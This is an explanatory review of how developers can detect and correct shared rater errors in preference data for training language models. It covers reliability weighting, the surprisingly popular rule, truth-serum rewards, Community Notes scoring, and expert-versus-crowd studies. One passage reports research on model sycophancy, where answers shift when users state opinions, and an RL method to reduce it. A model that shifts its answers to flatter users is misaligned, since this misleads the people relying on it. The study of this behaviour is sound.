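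They trained two models of seven and eight billion parameters, mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, or with variants of it. On two benchmarks, a language model compared the trained models' answers with those from older versions of GPT-4. For Llama-3-8B with DPO, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the extra weight for agreement it was 45.4%, so most of the gain came from the new labels. The largest gains came with a DPO variant called SimPO, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on the other benchmark from 73.1% to 80.1%, after an adjustment for length. A few results fell slightly.

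These gains don't show which kind of error the method removed. The right answers to these comparisons are unknown, and the language model that judged the results may share the raters' preferences. The method also reclassified many comparisons as ties, raising the share of ties from 12% to 29% in the larger group of raters, so it may have helped mainly by discarding close calls.

Giving more weight to comparisons where raters agree offers little protection from a shared error. In the crowd with 40% cue-followers, if Dawid-Skene has converged on labels that follow the citation, comparisons where the citation misleads still get a training weight of 0.54, against 0.69 for the rest. Even a comparison that splits raters equally gets 0.5.

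Aggregation needs several judgments per item, and developers often have only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid the problem by estimating raters' reliability while training the language model. They assume that rater $i$ gives the label $y$ to question $Q$ with probability

$$\beta_i\, P_\theta(y \mid Q) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model's own prediction, $K$ is the number of options and $\beta_i$ is the rater's reliability, between 0 and 1. A rater with $\beta_i = 0$ is treated as guessing at random and has no influence on the model. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together.

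A model trained with REALM on real labels of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, using one label per comment, was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, Dawid-Skene 91.6% and majority vote 84.9%. The researchers had built the training pool from the 150 workers who agreed most with the official labels and the 150 who agreed least, which exaggerates the differences that reliability weights can exploit. When they used trained raters of similar quality on another task, all the methods did about equally well. They didn't measure how often the workers made the same errors.

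They also simulated three raters on multiple-choice questions, one right 90% of the time and two right 10% of the time. Given the right answer, the raters' errors were independent. In the version closest to a shared error, all three leaned towards the same wrong option, regardless of the answers' content. REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations. Dawid-Skene failed when all three raters labelled every question, because the two bad raters determined the consensus. On a science test with four options, its model was right 19.4% of the time, worse than guessing, while REALM's was right 56.6% of the time.

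The result on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, is more surprising. A rater who is right 10% of the time on such a test picks the wrong answer 90% of the time, so most of the labels were wrong. The largest model scored 26.3% with ordinary training but 76.5% with REALM, close to the 77.8% it reached with correct labels. The labels alone can't explain this, because they are easier to fit by reversing the answers and relying on the two bad raters. The most likely explanation is that the model already knew many of the answers from pre-training, so the good rater's labels fitted its predictions best from the start. Consistent with this, a mid-sized model scored 40.9% when the reliability estimates adjusted slowly and 65.7% when they adjusted fast enough to take effect before the model had learned the wrong labels.

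If so, the model's prior knowledge replaces trusted labels, which helps when the model is more accurate than its raters. It would not help if the model already favoured answers with citations, because its predictions would then best match the labels of raters who follow that cue. REALM's reliability estimates are also least accurate when there are two options, as is usual in preference comparisons, and the method doesn't yet apply to free-form answers.

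### Reversing the votes of raters who are consistently wrong

If a rater is wrong on 90% of two-option questions, reversing their votes makes them right on 90%. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) do this in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* by giving each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ in the Bradley-Terry model, so that the log-odds of preferring A become $\alpha_k(s_A - s_B)$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the options' scores. Training makes $\alpha_k$ positive for reliable raters, close to zero for those who choose at random, and negative for those who consistently choose the worse option.

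They tested the method with simulated raters, some of them adversarial, in simulated robot tasks rather than on language models. It found the right direction for the reward in all 200 runs when three raters were reliable and one was adversarial, but never when one was reliable and three were adversarial. In a larger set of simulations with ten raters, it succeeded about 99% of the time whenever reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones.

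Ana's accuracy could be either 95% or 5% because reversing every score and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore can't show which side is reliable. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the majority decides which side is treated as reliable. They suggest that future work could use outside information to settle this.

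Reversing adversarial raters' votes helped when most raters were reliable. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with one adversarial rater in four, the method reached about 85% success, against nearly zero for a method that weighted raters equally. In a walking task, an adversarial rater was usually more useful than a random one when there were few comparisons, because reversed votes carry information that random votes lack.

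Cue-followers are right on 80% of items in the example, though, so their trust value should be positive. If a developer estimated trust only from items where the citation misleads, the value would be negative, and reversing the cue-followers' votes would make them wrong on the 80% of items where the citation is on the right answer.

### Predicting opinion with fewer raters

Sophisticated aggregation can still save money. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they were discussing politics with relatives of other generations. Answers ran from −5 to +5. They trained a small neural network to predict the distribution of answers in one half of the group from the answers of a few people in the other half. They compared the network with simple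 averaging that was adjusted towards the typical distribution.

With the full 11-point scale, the network needed 54% fewer people than averaging to predict equally well, and with a five-point scale it needed 44% fewer. With yes-or-no answers, it needed about 17 people to match averaging 18 people's answers. With a fine scale, a network can detect and adjust for a person's habitual harshness, for example, while averaging uses only the number of people on each side of each threshold.

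Developers often collect ratings on a fine scale and then keep only which answer won. Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that using the full scale could cut the number of ratings by about 20% in a project with 10,000 polarising items and 20 ratings each, after counting the extra ratings needed to train the network.

The target in this work is what the population would say, which is appropriate for attitudes because they have no right answer. For factual questions, the network would learn to predict the population's errors along with its sound judgments. If 58% of people would choose a false answer that includes a citation, a perfect network would predict 58% using responses from fewer people.

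### When the misled raters are also confident

Raters can also weight their own votes by saying how sure they are. AISI lists two forms of this weighting as an open question for AI training. One gives less weight to a rater's less confident choices, and the other gives less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. AISI cites Bahrami and colleagues (2010), in which pairs of people judged faint visual signals and could discuss what they had seen. Pairs whose members had similar ability did better together than the better member did alone, as expected if partners could tell each other how sure they were.

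Weighting by confidence works when the person who saw the signal better is also more confident. It can fail even if every rater states their confidence honestly and accurately. In the 20% crowd, cue-followers would say 80%, because the citation is right on 80% of items, and careful raters would say 70%. Weighting their votes by the log-odds of those figures gives the weights in the first reweighting above, and the crowd's accuracy on the misleading items falls from 100% to 39%. Removing poorly calibrated raters would not help, since the cue-followers are perfectly calibrated on average.

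In experiments published in 2012, Asher Koriat found the same problem in real judgments. He paired people's answers without letting them talk and took the answer of whoever was more confident. This improved accuracy on questions that most people got right but reduced it on questions that most people got wrong, where the less confident person's answer was more often correct. He argues that confidence tracks how common an answer is rather than whether it is correct, because people who rely on the same cues reach the same answer easily and feel sure of it.

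Weighting by confidence would help if raters who follow a cue knew they were guessing. In the crowd with 40% cue-followers, if they reported 60% confidence and the careful raters 70%, the weighted vote of a very large crowd would be right on every misleading item. Experiments on raters give limited reason to hope that cue-followers know they are guessing. Without a label, participants in the authorship-label study were slightly less confident about flawed arguments, but with a label the difference was not significant. Recchia's freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong.

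In the only test covered here that involved training a language model, Huang and colleagues removed the comparisons that raters had been least confident about. The DPO model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain from their full method. Its unadjusted win rate on the other benchmark fell from 39.5% to 38.7%. Again, this test doesn't separate random errors from shared ones.

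### Letting raters discuss

Raters who talk to each other can exchange reasons as well as votes. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a large live audience general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. People answered alone, and then small groups agreed on a joint estimate. The average of a few joint estimates was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's individual estimates. AISI cites the result and asks whether discussion before rating would similarly improve alignment.

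Whether groups correct a shared error depends on how they settle disagreements. In the crowd with 40% cue-followers, each person has a 42% chance of starting out right on an item where the citation misleads. If people form groups of five and each group adopts its majority view, 35% of groups are right, and pooling more groups makes the overall verdict almost certainly wrong. If one person who has the right answer can always convince the others, 93% of groups are right, and pooling them gives the right answer almost every time.

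Some errors are easy to demonstrate. A rater who clicks a dead link can show it to the other four, and a group member who knew that there are 538 electors could easily correct the false account of the Electoral College. With a drug dose or a point of contract law, a careful rater may suspect that the answer is wrong but be unable to prove it, while everyone in the group can follow the argument that the answer cites a health agency. A developer could find out which case applies by randomly assigning misleading items to groups or to the same number of separate raters, and comparing how often each gets them right.

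## Can a crowd's predictions, or a model of its bias, reveal the right answer?

A rater who rejects a cited answer because its facts are wrong may also realise that the citation will mislead most other people. Reliability weights and confidence ratings don't use that second insight. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy based a voting rule on it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017).

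### The surprisingly popular answer

Suppose you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what share of others will say yes. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them also predict a lot of yes votes because they expect others to get it wrong. So yes gets fewer votes than the crowd predicted, and no gets more. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than predicted, which here is no. The rule can also pick the majority's answer. Most people correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and yes gets more votes than predicted.

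Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks as judged by art professionals and by students. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On items where people had also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

The made-up crowd with 40% cue-followers shows why this can work. The cited answer is right on 80% of items, and it gets 82% of the votes when it is right and 58% when it is wrong. If the raters know these figures, a cue-follower expects the cited answer to get $0.8 \times 82 + 0.2 \times 58 = 77\%$ of the votes. A careful rater whose check favoured the cited answer expects 80%, and one whose check favoured the other answer expects 73%. On an item where the citation misleads, these groups make up 40%, 18% and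 42% of the crowd, so the average prediction is 76%. The cited answer gets only 58%, while the other answer gets 42% against a predicted 24%, so the method correctly picks the other answer. Where the citation helps, the average prediction is 78% and the cited answer gets 82%, so the method correctly picks the cited answer.

The people in this crowd don't need to know which kind of item they are looking at. Every prediction is a mixture of 82% and 58%, so the average always falls between them, and comparing the actual vote with that average shows which of the two cases applies. The predictions replace the expert labels that the developer used when only the votes were available.

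The rule needs many raters, because the gap between 78% and 82% is small:

| Raters per item | Majority vote, right overall | Surprisingly popular rule, right where the cue helps | Right where the cue misleads | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 85% | 68% | 91% | 73% |
| 101 | 81% | 88% | nearly 100% | 91% |
| Very many | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 11 raters, three votes against the cited answer are enough to overturn it, because the other eight votes are only 73% of the total, below the roughly 77% the raters predicted. The rule then does worse than a majority vote and slightly worse than a single rater. A developer could afford enough raters only for a small set of important items.

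The rule also depends on the raters who know better foreseeing the others' mistake. People often overestimate how many others agree with them, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. For example, a rater who clicks links may wrongly assume that everyone does. If every rater expects 75% of the others to agree with them, the average prediction for the wrong answer is $0.58 \times 75 + 0.42 \times 25 = 54\%$. The wrong answer gets 58%, which is more than predicted, so the rule picks it. If all raters expect the same level of agreement, and it is below 100%, the rule always returns the majority's verdict.

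Some raters must also be able to tell which answer is right. If careful raters can only guess, the cited answer gets 70% of the votes whether it is right or wrong, so no set of predictions can show which it is. This is a serious limit for answers about drug doses or tax law that no rater in the pool can check.

### Tests on forecasts and on panels of language models

Later tests on people have produced smaller gains. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies on forecasts of football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. The rule did slightly better than other ways of combining forecasts when they applied it to forecasts from people who had shown expertise on an objective measure. Forecasts are harder for the rule than questions about state capitals, because nobody yet knows the answer and better-informed people have only a slight edge.

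Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, found that the rule can do worse than a majority vote when the voters are language models. They estimated the models' predictions of one another from how often each pair gave the same answer across all the questions, rather than asking the models to make predictions. They proved that if the models err independently, the right answer's expected lead is smaller under this rule than under a majority vote. In a simulation with four models that were right on 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of two-option questions, the rule was right on 79.9% of questions and majority vote on 85.1%.

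The whole gap in that simulation comes from ties. When the models split two against two, majority vote picks an answer at random, while the rule chooses the answer of the pair whose votes are harder to predict, which is the less reliable pair. Ai and colleagues propose an inverse version that predicts each vote as if the other models had answered differently. In a tie, it chooses the more reliable pair's answer, and it was right 90.5% of the time.

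The researchers tested the rule on real questions with 16 panels of four models each. It did worse than majority vote in all 16 panels on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, but better in 15 of them on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers.

Ai and colleagues suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. The way they estimated each model's predictions of the other models' votes may matter as much. If a model's vote for an answer counts as evidence that other models will vote for it too, every estimated prediction leans toward agreement, as in the false-consensus case. The estimates don't capture the kind of prediction a person makes when they think a particular question will fool others.

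They tested the methods on hard questions, the 13,886 in MMLU on which at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority vote was right on 17.2% of these, the inverse rule on 18.7%, and their best method, which estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, on 24.8%. Random guessing would give 25%. Selecting questions this way guarantees poor results for majority vote, but the test also shows that knowing how often models agree does little to recover the right answer once they have agreed on a wrong one.

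### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Prelec had already used the idea in 2004 to design a payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. If $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and $y_k$ is one person's own prediction, a person who gave answer $a$ scores

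$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} + \sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

The first term rewards an answer that is more common than predicted. The second penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect prediction. On the misleading item above, the first term is about 0.56 for raters who chose the right answer and −0.27 for those who chose the wrong one. In a large enough group whose members share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

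Paying raters simply for matching one another would instead teach them to guess what the majority will say. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture. If the payment depends on giving the same label as another player, "lynx" is a better choice than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably can't tell the species.

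Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for eliciting honest answers without verification, including the truth serum, and found the evidence that they work "sparse and weak", mainly because they are complex and people don't respond to an incentive if they don't understand how to earn it. Simpler schemes look more promising. In one experiment, Karger and colleagues told some of 1,284 participants that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a group of proven forecasters. The participants told this made significantly more accurate forecasts than those given no such incentive. However, a developer whose raters are all non-experts may have no stronger group to use as a reference. Lehmann also advises against these schemes wherever someone can check even some of the answers, because scoring people against the truth gives a better incentive.

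A language model doesn't need to understand the truth serum to be trained on it, because reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards higher scores either way. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this to try to reduce sycophancy. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each including an opinion from the user. For each training question, a small model, SmolLM3-3B, produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The 64 responses served as the crowd, and each response's truth-serum score was its reward. The training used no correct answers or human judgments.

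On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. An existing method that trains on correct answers did slightly better with about one eightieth of the computation. The result also didn't carry over well to other models. Three of the five base models barely changed on this test, and the researchers chose the saved version of a fourth by hand after looking at its accuracy. They trained each version only once.

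The truth serum may not work here for the reason the theory gives. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded the model only for accurate predictions, sycophancy fell nearly as much, and they can't explain why. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to almost everything.

Even if the reward worked perfectly, it would correct only errors caused by pressure from the user. The 64 responses come from one model, so they share its misconceptions. The reward trains the model to report what it believes without that pressure, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that this would preserve a false belief.

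### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), overrules majorities in a different way. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Wojcik and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, named after the feature's original title. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

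$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is in general. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a line, and their product is positive if they are on the same side. The line has no preset meaning. The program searches for the values that best predict the actual ratings, a technique called matrix factorisation, and the line ends up representing whatever most divides the raters, which tends to be left against right. The program also penalises large values, and it penalises large $i_n$ five times as heavily as large $f_u$ or $f_n$, so it attributes a high rating to shared viewpoint when it can and only the remainder to the note's general helpfulness. In the published version, a note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 to appear.

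Suppose the average rating is 0.5 and there are two camps, at +1 and −1. The first camp rates a partisan note 1.0 on average and the second rates it 0.2. Leaving out the penalties and differences in generosity, the program has to solve $0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1.0$ and $0.5 + i_n - f_n = 0.2$. This gives $i_n = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.4$, so the note doesn't appear. If the first camp is four times as large as the second, the note's plain average is 0.84, but $i_n$ is still 0.1. This method gives the same protection as a politically balanced crowd without recruiting equal numbers from each side.

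The method can't remove an error that both camps make. Suppose a false note cites an official-looking page and both camps give it an average of 0.95. Then $i_n = 0.45$ and $f_n = 0$, the same values a true note with those ratings would get. Agreement across political lines is good evidence against political bias, but people on the left and the right may trust citations equally.

Cue-following could be the dividing line if it separated the raters more than anything else did. In the made-up crowd, if cue-followers and careful raters count equally, support for the cited answer is 85% when it is right and 65% when it is wrong. With a threshold of 75%, the cited answer passes only when it is right, and neither answer passes on misleading items, which the developer could send to an expert. But each rater would have to judge many items that others also judge, and if raters were more divided over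 politics or taste, that division would become the dividing line instead.

The notes that X shows appear to be accurate, at least on one topic. Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues (2024, *JAMA*) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Volunteers can look things up before writing or rating a note, so the method isn't the only possible cause of this accuracy. They also didn't check the notes that X withheld.

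### Trusting a choice less when it looks biased

A developer who suspects a particular bias can try to model it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, did this inside the Bradley-Terry model. Like Hosseini and colleagues, they multiply the gap between the two answers' scores by a trust value $w$, but they set it separately for each comparison instead of each rater. A choice with a trust value close to zero teaches the model almost nothing. The value is

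$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias, $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which trust falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice with $D = 0.2$ gets a trust value of 0.95 and one with $D = 0.8$ gets 0.05.

The estimate applies to the answer the rater chose, not to the question. For example, a well-known question describes Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method gives that answer less weight but gives full weight to a rater who chooses the first.

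In the main experiment, Horter and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that test for 29 biases and made the biased answer the preferred one in three out of four comparisons. A seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 1.8% after training with a fixed trust value, but rose to 67.6% with the adjusted value. Its accuracy on a separate truthfulness test barely changed.

These comparisons were simulations, and the language model that estimated $D$ supplied most of the missing knowledge. It identified the more biased of the two answers 82% of the time, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the types it consistently got backwards. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with fixed trust. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and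 colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random trust values, so it isn't clear how much the simulated raters' choices added to the language model's judgements.

The Linda question also needs no outside knowledge, so a model can detect the mistake from the wording. But a model needs the correct dose to judge whether a citation misled a rater in an answer about a drug dose. Without it, the model can only discount every vote for a cited answer, and the result depends on the size of the discount. Suppose 40% of a large crowd follow the citation, and each vote for the cited answer counts as a fraction of a vote. The verdict is right on every item if that fraction is between 0.22 and 0.72. Above that range, the crowd still gets items wrong when the cited answer is wrong. Below it, the answer without the citation always wins, which is right on only 20% of items. Style control can overcorrect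 for the same reason.

### When one impression colours every rating

Developers often ask raters to score an answer on several criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and helpfulness. A strong impression on one criterion can influence the scores on the others, which psychologists call the halo error. Raters may also score everything leniently.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, measured how ratings on different criteria influence each other when workers give them together. On a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 549 workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 589 rated 36 personal profiles for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. The ratings were collected in two ways, with each task covering either one criterion or all five. Ito and Kashima treated the single-criterion ratings as unbiased and extended a statistical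 aggregation model to allow for influence between criteria. They report that the extended models reduced the bias and gave more accurate results from the five-criterion ratings.

The correction has a clear financial benefit, since five separate tasks cost 10 cents and one combined task cost 5. But it can remove only the bias that the separate tasks avoid. Ito and Kashima acknowledge that someone who scores only a text's readability may still be swayed by their overall impression of it. If confident prose raises accuracy scores equally in the separate and combined tasks, the increase will remain in the model's estimate of quality.

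### Why choices alone can't separate values from errors

Horter and colleagues, like Ito and Kashima, had to decide in advance what an unbiased judgment looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such decision is unavoidable. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$.

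Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner, or way of choosing actions given a reward function, always connects the two. The person may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, want the opposite and be wrong every time, or want nothing and act out of habit. More observation doesn't help, because this holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI system that acted on the wrong account could do great harm. Whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

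When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so an account in which a person pursues their goals is about as simple as one in which they work against the opposite goals. The three accounts above are also close to the simplest possible, since a short program can construct each of them from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic accounts are more complex because they have to specify many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong accounts.

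Dawid-Skene and the truth serum both have a milder form of this sign problem. The truth serum gives a group the same reward if everyone reports the opposite of what they believe. In both methods, the starting point determines which solution is reached, and with the truth serum, training starts near the model's honest answers.

For a reward model, the more pressing question is how much of a preference is an error. In the crowd with 40% cue-followers, the votes fit a score of 0.60 for being right and 0.92 for having a citation. Raters who valued citations, for example because they wanted something to read next, could produce exactly the same votes. So could raters for whom half of the 0.92 was value and half was error. A developer who removes the 0.92 as a mistake may therefore be removing something raters valued. Collecting more comparisons would measure the 0.92 more precisely but wouldn't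 show how to divide it between value and error.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, a claim about what people want or what counts as rational that no observation of behaviour can establish. They point out that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. A developer who treats the Bradley-Terry model's scores as what people really want is already making one, because all deviations from those scores then count as random noise. That assumption is too strong when errors are systematic. The agreement penalty rests on a narrower one, that a model shouldn't endorse a false belief more often because of training.

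Factual questions are easier than questions of value because the developer has already decided that a true answer is better than a false one. The result concerns what behaviour alone can show, and an expert's label or a program's test results add other data. Even a small number of these helped Horter and colleagues identify which biases their language model had backwards.

For features that are partly a matter of taste, a developer can vary the conditions under which raters choose. If adding a dead link changes their choices, calling that change an error still requires an assumption, but few people would dispute that a dead link adds nothing. If the feature is a real link or an extra paragraph of explanation, the developer could show raters the comparison again after they have had time to read the source, and treat their second choice as closer to what they want. This assumption is plausible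 but less secure, since Recchia's freelancers became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research.

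## Do experts make better raters, and how can they be identified?

An expert's label can reveal an error that other raters share, which counting votes can't, and several of the corrections described so far need at least a few expert labels. A developer could also have experts do all the rating. But experts cost more, and hiring them is worthwhile only if they notice errors that other raters miss and the developer can tell who the experts are.

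### Professional translators against a crowd

Translation is a good test because a fluent sentence can misstate the original. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used news translations from the 2020 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The data included ten German versions of each of 1,418 English segments (roughly, sentences) and ten English versions of each of 2,000 Chinese segments. People had written three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and machines had produced the rest. The professional raters didn't know which were which.

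Crowd workers and professional translators scored the segments on the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd gave one score per segment and the professionals gave three. A separate group of six professionals marked the individual errors instead. A major error cost five points, a minor one usually cost one, and a segment too garbled to analyse cost 25. Freitag and colleagues treated these error counts as the standard, on the grounds that any overall score rests implicitly on the errors a rater has noticed. The ranks of five translations show how much the choice of rater mattered:

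| Translation | Original WMT ranking | Crowd, 0 to 6 scale | Professionals, 0 to 6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, person A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, person's paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, person A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, person B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English, THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

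Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For translations from Chinese, the crowd's top choice was a machine translation that the professionals ranked seventh. Across all ten translations from Chinese, the crowd's ranking has a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking by errors, while the professionals' scores on the same scale the crowd used match the error ranking almost perfectly. For English to German, the crowd's correlation was much higher, at 0.90.

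The crowd rated translations more generously than professionals did, especially the poor ones. The best German translation averaged 5.31 from the crowd and 5.16 from the professionals, while the worst averaged 4.85 and 3.32. Because the crowd's generosity grew as the translations got worse, its scores differed much less between good and bad ones. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier evaluation in 11 languages in which crowd workers also scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

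Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers also share a preference for literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. Their evidence is the German paraphrase, which linguists made by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. Crowd workers ranked two machine translations above it, while professionals ranked none above it. However, the paraphrase came tenth in the original competition, where the raters were a mix of researchers and translators, so lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. Chance may have affected that result, because those raters covered fewer than half of the segments on average and judged different documents for different systems.

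Chance may also explain some of the crowd's poor result on translations from Chinese, because the crowd gave a third as many scores per segment as the professionals and its averages all fell within 0.28 points of each other. Professionals also set the standard, so any habits they share would count in their favour. But most of the major errors were mistranslated words and phrases, which another bilingual reader could confirm.

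Expert rating was expensive even at this scale. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a developer would need 951 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English to reproduce the full ranking closely. Professionals also disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement under this method of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which was still better than under simpler methods.

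### English teachers and hurried workers

Part of experts' advantage may come from taking more care rather than knowing more. For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowd workers and English teachers rate short stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. People wrote some of the stories, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model, wrote the rest. The teachers distinguished the two kinds, but workers who saw one story at a time gave both similar scores, even after the researchers admitted only people from English-speaking countries with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%.

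Those filters were weak because few clients reject work, and an estimated 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds per story. Mechanical Turk's records overstated the time spent, since workers can open several tasks at once. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds had a true median of 13, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. When Karpinska and colleagues repeated one task on three days with different workers, agreement on coherence was 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

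Workers did rate the human stories higher when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side. Apparently they could notice the difference but had lacked a point of reference. This is good news for developers who collect comparisons, although in RLHF both answers usually come from a model and may be bad in the same way. The teachers also had trouble with GPT-2's stories, taking longer over them than over the human ones and agreeing less about them.

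Both studies tested systems far weaker than current ones. Current models make fewer mistakes that a careful reader can spot without knowing the subject, so subject knowledge probably matters more now, relative to care, but these experiments can't show how much more.

### How far do physicians agree?

More recent work on medical answers has measured how often experts agree. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, checks a model's answers to health questions against a list of criteria. To see how reliable these checks are, OpenAI had physicians judge whether particular answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

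Most cases had two physicians, who judged the criterion met 77% of the time. If they had voted at random at that rate, they would have split on about 35% of cases. Their agreement was well above chance but far from complete. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

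Differences in the physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. Their model has no term for whether an answer actually met the criterion, so this share includes real differences between good and bad answers and doesn't measure how much the physicians disagreed.

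When a prompt left out context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for prompts without uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference (the odds were 1.01 times as high). Developers could reduce some disagreement by writing fuller questions, but this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

The physicians' differences mostly changed direction from case to case, so asking more physicians about each case would probably cancel much of the noise. The data don't show whether physicians were right when they agreed. There was also no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged, so they could have missed a real effect.

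### Three psychiatrists who disagreed in a consistent direction

In mental health, expert disagreement can be less random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented messages from people in distress. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the responses. The psychiatrists practised together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, then each scored every response alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

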